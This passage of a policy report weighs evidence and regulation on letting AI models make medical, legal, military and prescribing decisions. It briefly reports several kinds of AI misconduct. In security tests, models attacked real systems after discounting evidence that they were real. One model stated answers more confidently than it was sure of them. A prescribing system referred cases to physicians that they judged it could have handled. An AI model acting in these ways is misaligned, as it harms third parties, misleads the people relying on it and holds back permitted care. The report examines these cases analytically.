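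In the stroke study, the benefit depended on who was deciding. Junior physicians who did not specialise in stroke improved from 60% to 85%, while junior specialists improved from 67% to 83%. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found that a model also helped students, who have even less experience. The case for relying on a model is strong in a small hospital at night, which may have only a junior non-specialist on duty. A stroke centre would be replacing its specialist team, and the stroke study couldn't have shown a model beating that team, because it counted the team's decisions as the correct answers.

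Accuracy also gives every wrong treatment the same weight. A clot-dissolving drug given to the wrong patient can cause a fatal bleed, while withholding it from a patient who needs it can leave them disabled. Yan and colleagues did assess the safety of the models' written output. Even with the researchers' structured prompts, the models hallucinated in 21% of cases on average and left out something important in 25%.

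### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green for no problem, yellow for a possible problem and red for a serious one, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

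*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians reviewed a selection of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. This amounts to one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits, which implies that clinicians without the tool made such errors in about a third of visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result.

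Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial at Penda with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The two groups were unevenly spread across the 16 clinics (at one, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group). After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may therefore have helped a little or not at all.

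Yet expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's records and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even much better decisions may hardly change the results.

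The trial was too small to show much about rare, serious cases, which matter more in deciding how much authority a model should have. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's six deaths and 27 hospital admissions to the tool, but researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a baby with a heart defect. A few such catches could justify the tool, or a few missed emergencies could undo its benefit, without visibly changing the failure rate.

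The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts thought 716 of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. At least 634 of those decisions concerned advice the experts had rated safe and appropriate, since only 82 alerts fell outside that rating. On these cases the model's judgment looks better than the clinicians'. But the sample contains only problems the model had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many the model missed.

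### When the reviewer has met the patient

Reviewers who read only the notes can't know what the clinician forgot to ask. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patient and later rated both plans without being told which was which. Neither plan affected the patient's treatment.

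The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and nearly always said the model had helped. The physicians mostly disagreed. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans that risked long-term harm fell from 8.6% by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

The researchers also gave the notes for 59 selected patients to academic doctors who had never met them. These doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans and a rate about 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The physicians who had examined these patients found a drop of only about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The academic doctors may have been right, since much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose long-term risks they may have known better. But the result is a reason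 to doubt that the 16% fall in diagnostic errors at Penda meant an equal improvement in care, because the reviewers there also had only the records.

Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory tests as a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Before seeing the model's comments, the health workers wanted to test 54% of patients for malaria, though only 2.6% had symptoms and a positive result. The comments slightly reduced the share they wanted to test. The comments also led to more tests for urinary infections and anaemia, but these tests didn't find significantly more patients with either condition. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

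A study in Lagos shows why written answers can give a more favorable picture. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, asked 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers to answer 15 common questions about topics such as pregnancy and contraception, first alone and then with ChatGPT-3.5. Four clinicians rated the 1,080 answers. The assisted answers scored higher on every measure, including accuracy and safety, though the median for those two was 4 out of 5 with or without ChatGPT. The assisted answers were also 60% longer. Participants had already answered each question once, so some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt.

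Community health workers gained the most, as the least experienced physicians did in the stroke study. The health workers also reported disagreeing with ChatGPT less often than the doctors and nurses did. The people who benefit most from a model may therefore be the least likely to notice its errors.

### Patients who ask for themselves

Someone at home with a headache who doesn't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine instead. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in written medical scenarios, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

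Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming a condition.

Much of the information got lost in the conversation. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important facts. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least roughly two-thirds of conversations, but only 34% of the conditions they suggested were correct, and users were hardly better at picking out the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark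 room.

Neither exam questions on the same conditions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The three models are old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts, but only another trial with people could show whether they are. Giving the model the final say wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would still depend on the patient for information.

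### How urgent is it?

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's health tool underrated 52% of emergencies, but that figure comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The tool didn't underrate the emergency in any of its 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, so including those would reduce the rate to 17%.

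In the asthma case, the tool identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide, a sign of failing breathing, but gave reasons to discount it. The researchers write that no experienced clinician would delay treatment in the cases the tool missed. If so, the tool failed in cases that experienced clinicians would have handled correctly. This is plausible, but the study compared the tool with an answer key that three physicians had agreed on, not with clinicians handling the same cases under ordinary pressure.

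In another case from that study, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The tool displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood tests. Those tests would be very unlikely to reassure a nurse, so it takes less evidence to conclude that a person would do better here.

How researchers ask the question also changes the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five leading models on the same emergency cases. The models underrated the urgency of 17% when they had to choose one of four letters, as in the original test, and 50% when they answered freely. All the free answers that counted as failures recommended same-day care. Most free answers also told the patient to check or report something that would make the case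 more urgent, as a nurse on the telephone might. Recommending same-day care is a much less serious error than recommending a two-day wait, though it could still be too late for someone struggling to breathe.

Later tests have the same difficulty with severity. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time, but half of the 50 cases needed emergency care. A program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored only 50% but missed no emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 severely underrated the risk in one of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in three and Grok 4.1 in five. These counts are more useful to a regulator than an average, but are too small to rank the models reliably.

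Evidence from actual use is somewhat more reassuring. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review covering several kinds of AI, found that tools underrated the urgency of 2% to 17% of cases, and that no study reported a serious injury or death caused by a tool. But patients don't always follow a tool's advice. In one of the studies, 53% of those directed to emergency care did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

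### Judges and a disputed answer key

No test can settle whether a judge was right, the way a laboratory test can settle whether a patient had malaria. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. In the case, a military commander had been convicted of helping others commit atrocities. Versions of the case differed in whether he was remorseful or defiant, which should not affect the legal question, and in whether the included precedent supported upholding or overturning the conviction.

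When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction of a remorseful war-crimes defendant, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did. Overall, the judges were more lenient towards the remorseful defendant, though none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o showed no such leniency. It behaved more like law students who had taken part in the same experiment, and few people would trust students to decide such cases.

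GPT-4o's errors may also have been biased towards upholding convictions. When the precedent favoured overturning the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it 16 percentage points more often than the students did. The gap could be chance, but such a bias would do the most harm to people who should go free.

In the case used in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), a court had to decide which state's law applied to a woman badly hurt in a car accident. She would receive $750,000 under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which caps such payments. GPT-5 gave the answer the experiment's designers considered correct in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time.

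Part of that gap depends on what counts as an error. In versions set in a Wyoming court, a fixed rule required the law of the state where the accident happened. In South Dakota, the court had to choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took that to mean the state where both people lived, but Posner and Saran point out that a judge might legitimately read the standard differently. If the four versions in each court count equally, the judges agreed with the designers 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. GPT-5's lead was 23 percentage points under Wyoming's rule, where the answer key is most secure.

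Most of the judges' departures from the expected answer avoided the cap, so they may have wanted a disfigured woman to receive full compensation. Some legal theorists think judges should sometimes bend the law to avoid injustice, and that doing so helps the law develop and maintains public trust. On that view, GPT-5's perfect score shows that it follows rules but is little evidence that it would be a good judge. But a judge who bends a rule without admitting it gives the losing side nothing to challenge on appeal, which weakens the claim that human judges are more accountable.

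The experiment supports using models to apply clear rules consistently. It doesn't measure rare errors, because the 200 runs covered only eight versions of one case. It also can't show which decisions are just, so people have to decide that before they can say whether a model was mistaken to follow a rule or depart from it.

### Where the performance view has support

The performance view is best supported where someone has already gathered the facts, the question has a checkable answer, and the person who would otherwise decide has little specialist training. The stroke study meets these conditions fairly well, although answers were scored against a team's decision rather than the patients' recovery. For models that advise clinicians in ordinary practice, the evidence supports a small benefit at most, and passing a medical exam isn't enough to justify letting a chatbot make the decision.

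Even a large lead in accuracy doesn't show whom a switch from people to a model would harm. The 10% of diagnoses that the system in *From Tool to Teammate* got wrong could all be ones that clinicians would also have missed, or all ones they would have got right. The totals would be the same either way, as in the earlier example with 1,000 cases, but a hospital could protect the patients harmed by a switch only if it knew what kinds of cases the system gets wrong and clinicians get right.

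To learn whether a current model diagnoses better than clinicians, researchers would have to follow real patients whom both had diagnosed independently, and report the cases that only one side got wrong and the harm that resulted in each. Most of the clinical trials discussed here used GPT-4o or older models, so today's systems may do better than these results suggest, particularly when patients leave out facts.

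## The limits set so far and the reasons given for them

Legislators, courts and AI companies have not waited for such trials to limit what models may decide. They usually justify the limits by citing models' errors or the need for someone to answer for the decision, and seldom mention a lack of understanding. The reason given for a limit matters because it determines what evidence could later justify lifting it.

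### Rights to a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan might. A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

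If the argument from answerability is right, a defendant is owed roughly these rights. None of them depends on how often the system errs, so a more accurate model would not weaken the case for them.

The word "solely" is the weak point, since a company could pay a clerk to approve whatever the system proposes. European data protection authorities responded with guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, so a system can count as deciding even if it formally only makes recommendations.

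Several US states have passed narrower laws about health insurers. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, though software may still approve it. The difference makes sense if a wrongful denial does more harm than a wrongful payment. Patients who are refused care also need a person with whom they can dispute the decision.

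But a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee that the doctor has reviewed the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, and the algorithm was not a language model. Even so, a law that requires only a doctor's decision could permit the same practice. To prevent this, Arizona's law requires the insurer's medical director to use independent medical judgment. A regulator could enforce that more easily by checking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software.

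### Oversight and accuracy under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build "high-risk" systems, which include those that help judges interpret the law, assess claims for public benefits or sort emergency patients. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively, which means knowing its limits, watching for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and being able to override or stop it. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, and the developer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The preamble adds that AI may support judges but that humans must make the final decision.

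Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of the person. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most of the uses above and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Even on the original timetable, the duties would be too new to show whether they reduce harm.

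In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) criticise European regulators for relying on accuracy as the main remedy for hallucination. They describe a paradox in which a more accurate system gives users a false sense of certainty, so they stop checking its answers. Lawyers, for example, could stop checking citations as fake ones become rarer, because checking would seem like a waste of time.

People who never check benefit from every gain in accuracy, so the paradox doesn't apply to them. The paradox is a good reason to combine accuracy rules with oversight rules, as the AI Act does. But the Act's oversight rules mostly cover what a reviewer must be able to do. Evidence that reviewers miss errors suggests that regulators should also measure what reviewers actually catch.

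### Bans on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law's stated purpose is to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy. This combines concerns about competence and accountability, since a chatbot, unlike a therapist, has no licence that can be revoked.

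Some evidence supports the concern about competence. OpenAI's health tool showed a crisis helpline to a man who had thought about taking pills, but stopped when his message also included normal blood test results. Older chatbots were also bad at acknowledging users' false beliefs, which could matter for patients with delusions. But neither result compares a chatbot with what the patient would otherwise have had.

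For many people, the alternative to a therapy chatbot is no care at all. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that shortages leave up to 500,000 Utah residents without adequate mental health care. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in which people with depression improved considerably more over four weeks than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial supports only supervised use. But it does show that a complete ban can deprive people of something useful.

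Defenders of a ban can reply that a bad therapist may be worse than none and that desperate people are poor judges of quality, which is a good argument against untested products. But the Illinois law keeps out a product that has done well in a trial, while people there can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot that may never have been tested as a therapist. The law sets no standard that a system could meet to be allowed, so the ban could remain even after the evidence stops supporting it.

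Utah instead regulates mental health chatbots. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a 2025 law requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information. Disclosure lets people choose whether to use an AI chatbot, but it doesn't help them judge how good the chatbot is.

### What courts require

American lawyers already had a duty to make sure their filings were sound, and most judges who punish invented citations rely on that duty. Some courts have added specific rules. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library.

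The reason given for this rule is error, and the evidence supports it well. Invented cases are common enough to burden courts and easy to look up. The rule applies however the lawyer found the case, so it also covers human carelessness and won't become obsolete when models improve. But it mentions only legal authorities, so it would not have covered the witnesses and police testimony that ChatGPT invented in the New Mexico murder appeal.

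Guidance for judges concerns responsibility as well as error. The December 2023 guidance for England and Wales reminds judges that they are personally responsible for material produced in their name. The July 2025 interim guidance for US federal courts cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends that users independently verify its output.

The two federal rulings that contained fabrications support the advice to verify. They don't support the advice against delegation in the same way, because both judges had kept the authority to decide and signed the rulings without noticing the errors. In the experiment on which state's law applied to a car accident, GPT-5 also followed the rules more consistently than the participating judges did. Courts that want to keep models from deciding cases therefore have a stronger argument based on the defendant's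 claim to an accountable judge than one based on accuracy.

### What AI companies require

AI companies also set limits through the terms that customers accept. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, law, insurance and policing without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review a model's output before it is final in fields such as healthcare and law. The requirement applies only to products whose output goes to consumers, so it doesn't cover everything a business does with a model internally.

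These policies apply across borders, and developers can change them faster than a legislature can amend a law. But developers rarely see whether a customer's reviewer spent ten minutes or one second on a case, and they earn money from the customers they would have to punish.

Companies also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should acknowledge uncertainty and convey no more or less confidence than it has.

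The ranking correctly treats a confident error as the worst outcome. But a model has to either answer or stay silent while it is still uncertain whether its answer is right, and the better choice depends on how much worse an error is than silence, which a ranking doesn't specify.

A model may also fall short of its developer's guidelines. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 confidently stated some answers it was unsure of. A hospital should therefore base a model's authority on its measured calibration, whatever those guidelines recommend.

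### Fully autonomous weapons

The most public dispute over whether models' unreliability is a reason to limit their use began in early 2026. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted AI companies to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which already supplied Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

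On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. Better models could remove this objection. Amodei accepted that the weapons may one day prove critical for national defence, and had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) defends the surveillance exception on the ground that such surveillance violates fundamental rights, an objection that better models would not remove.

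Amodei's second argument about weapons in the statement is that without proper oversight they can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgment of trained troops. Amodei went on to ask for guardrails that don't exist yet, so this is still a temporary argument about reliability, although it sounds like the view that machines lack judgment.

According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said the dispute was about one principle, that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes. It did not defend the models' reliability. It also said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". DW reports that Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

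In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the decision, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk. The case depended on a government purchasing law, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a language model can be trusted to choose targets.

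The public evidence on that question is indirect, but it favours Anthropic's position. Nobody has published a record of language models selecting real targets, and an army could hardly collect the tens of thousands of comparable decisions needed to rule out rare disasters. An enemy also has a strong incentive to look for inputs that fool the model. In security tests Anthropic described in September, its models attacked real systems because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. A weapon that made a similar mistake could kill people before anyone noticed.

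The Pentagon's reply is stronger on who should set the limit. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a company's refusal covers only its own products, so the military can buy from a competitor with fewer scruples. The AI Act doesn't set a limit either, because it exempts military systems. A Pentagon directive from 2023 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A limit in law would be more legitimate than one in a contract, and would last longer. Until such a law exists, a supplier that believes its product is unsafe for some use has good reason not to sell it for that use.

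### Authority in stages in Utah

Utah's prescription pilots come closest to the middle view, which would grant a model authority one task at a time, based on its performance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is more reluctant to test a use if a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. It has so far excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot, and has also excluded emergency care.

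To get an acne prescription from Nolla Health's system, a patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The system must stop or pass the case to a physician if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's account of the stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
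2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a person.

The state's description largely matches this, but ASCO AI in Oncology reported closer supervision in the later stages, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

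### What the reviews can detect

If reviewers find no serious error in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a system that makes a serious error in a share *r* of cases has a (1 − *r*)ⁿ chance of making none in *n* cases, and that chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*.

| Cases without a serious error | Stage with about that many cases | The true rate could still be up to |
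|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, approval beforehand | 3% |
| 250 | Doctronic, approval beforehand, for each group of drugs | 1.2% |
| 500 | Nolla, review of every case afterwards | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | Legion Health (psychiatric renewals), review afterwards | 0.3% |

A service with a serious error rate of 0.6% would make 600 serious errors in 100,000 prescriptions. That rate may be tolerable for acne cream, because few errors with the permitted drugs can do lasting harm, but it would be far too high for chemotherapy.

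The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error and that later patients resemble the first ones. If reviewers recognise only 70% of serious errors, the limit for 500 cases rises from 0.6% to about 0.86%. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that the system always mishandles, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 has it.

Monthly samples are even weaker. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and six contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 has about a 53% chance of containing none of the six. Over three months, the samples have about a 15% chance of missing all 18. Reviewing every case with a side effect helps only when the patient notices and reports it. The company would probably find more errors with the same number of reviews if it chose half of the sample from unusual cases, such as patients with several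 other conditions.

Utah has corrected one weakness of this kind. Doctronic's system, which renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, or about 1.3 per drug. The AI office says each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own.

### How much agreement is enough

How often physicians agree with a system is easier to measure than how often it makes serious errors, but harder to interpret. Before its pilot, Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans had matched physicians' decisions in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to IT Brief UK. In the pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals. The first figure may have been accurate, but it was a poor guide to the second because the tasks were different.

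ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* adds that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system passed 28% of all requests to a physician, who thought it overcautious in 31% of those. Physicians therefore agreed with the system's choice on about 85% of requests, and in more than half of the disagreements they thought it was too cautious.

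State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other, so its agreement rate may be as good as a human colleague's. If so, requiring near-perfect agreement could hold a system to a standard that physicians don't meet themselves. Legion's system must reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 cases, which allows four disagreements. Its task is narrower, so this may be achievable, but the state could interpret the result better if it also had two physicians judge the same cases independently.

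### Whether the supervision is real

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Its members cited no error by the system in their letter. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

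The Utah Department of Commerce refused, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer at the time, but it will no longer apply once the system issues renewals before anyone reviews them. The department's other safeguards would still apply: the system has to check for side effects and interactions, patients must see a clinician at regular intervals, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review.

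Accountability weakens in the later phases. Drug Topics (2026) reports that the system will then decide by itself while a Doctronic physician remains the named prescriber. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found meaningful guardrails but unresolved questions about accountability and little evidence from before the launch. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether Nolla's system needs federal approval as a medical device.

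The state can reply that patients give up no legal rights. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets anyone harmed seek any legal remedy from the company, and lets the office end the pilot at any time for any reason. Companies must also carry insurance or be able to pay claims themselves. These terms ensure that somebody pays for a mistake and give the company a reason to avoid one, but the named physician may still be unable to explain a prescription to the patient who received it.

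Supporters of the pilots mostly argue that they improve access to care. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month and needs no appointment, and its chief executive says the aim is to help people who would otherwise wait a long time or go without care. That argument is plausible, but about three months into Doctronic's pilot the state had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had postponed most measurements of benefit until later phases. The state should make those measurements before it extends any pilot. It should also measure how many patients would otherwise have gone untreated, because a small risk of error is much easier to justify for a patient with no doctor than for one who could have seen a doctor the same week.
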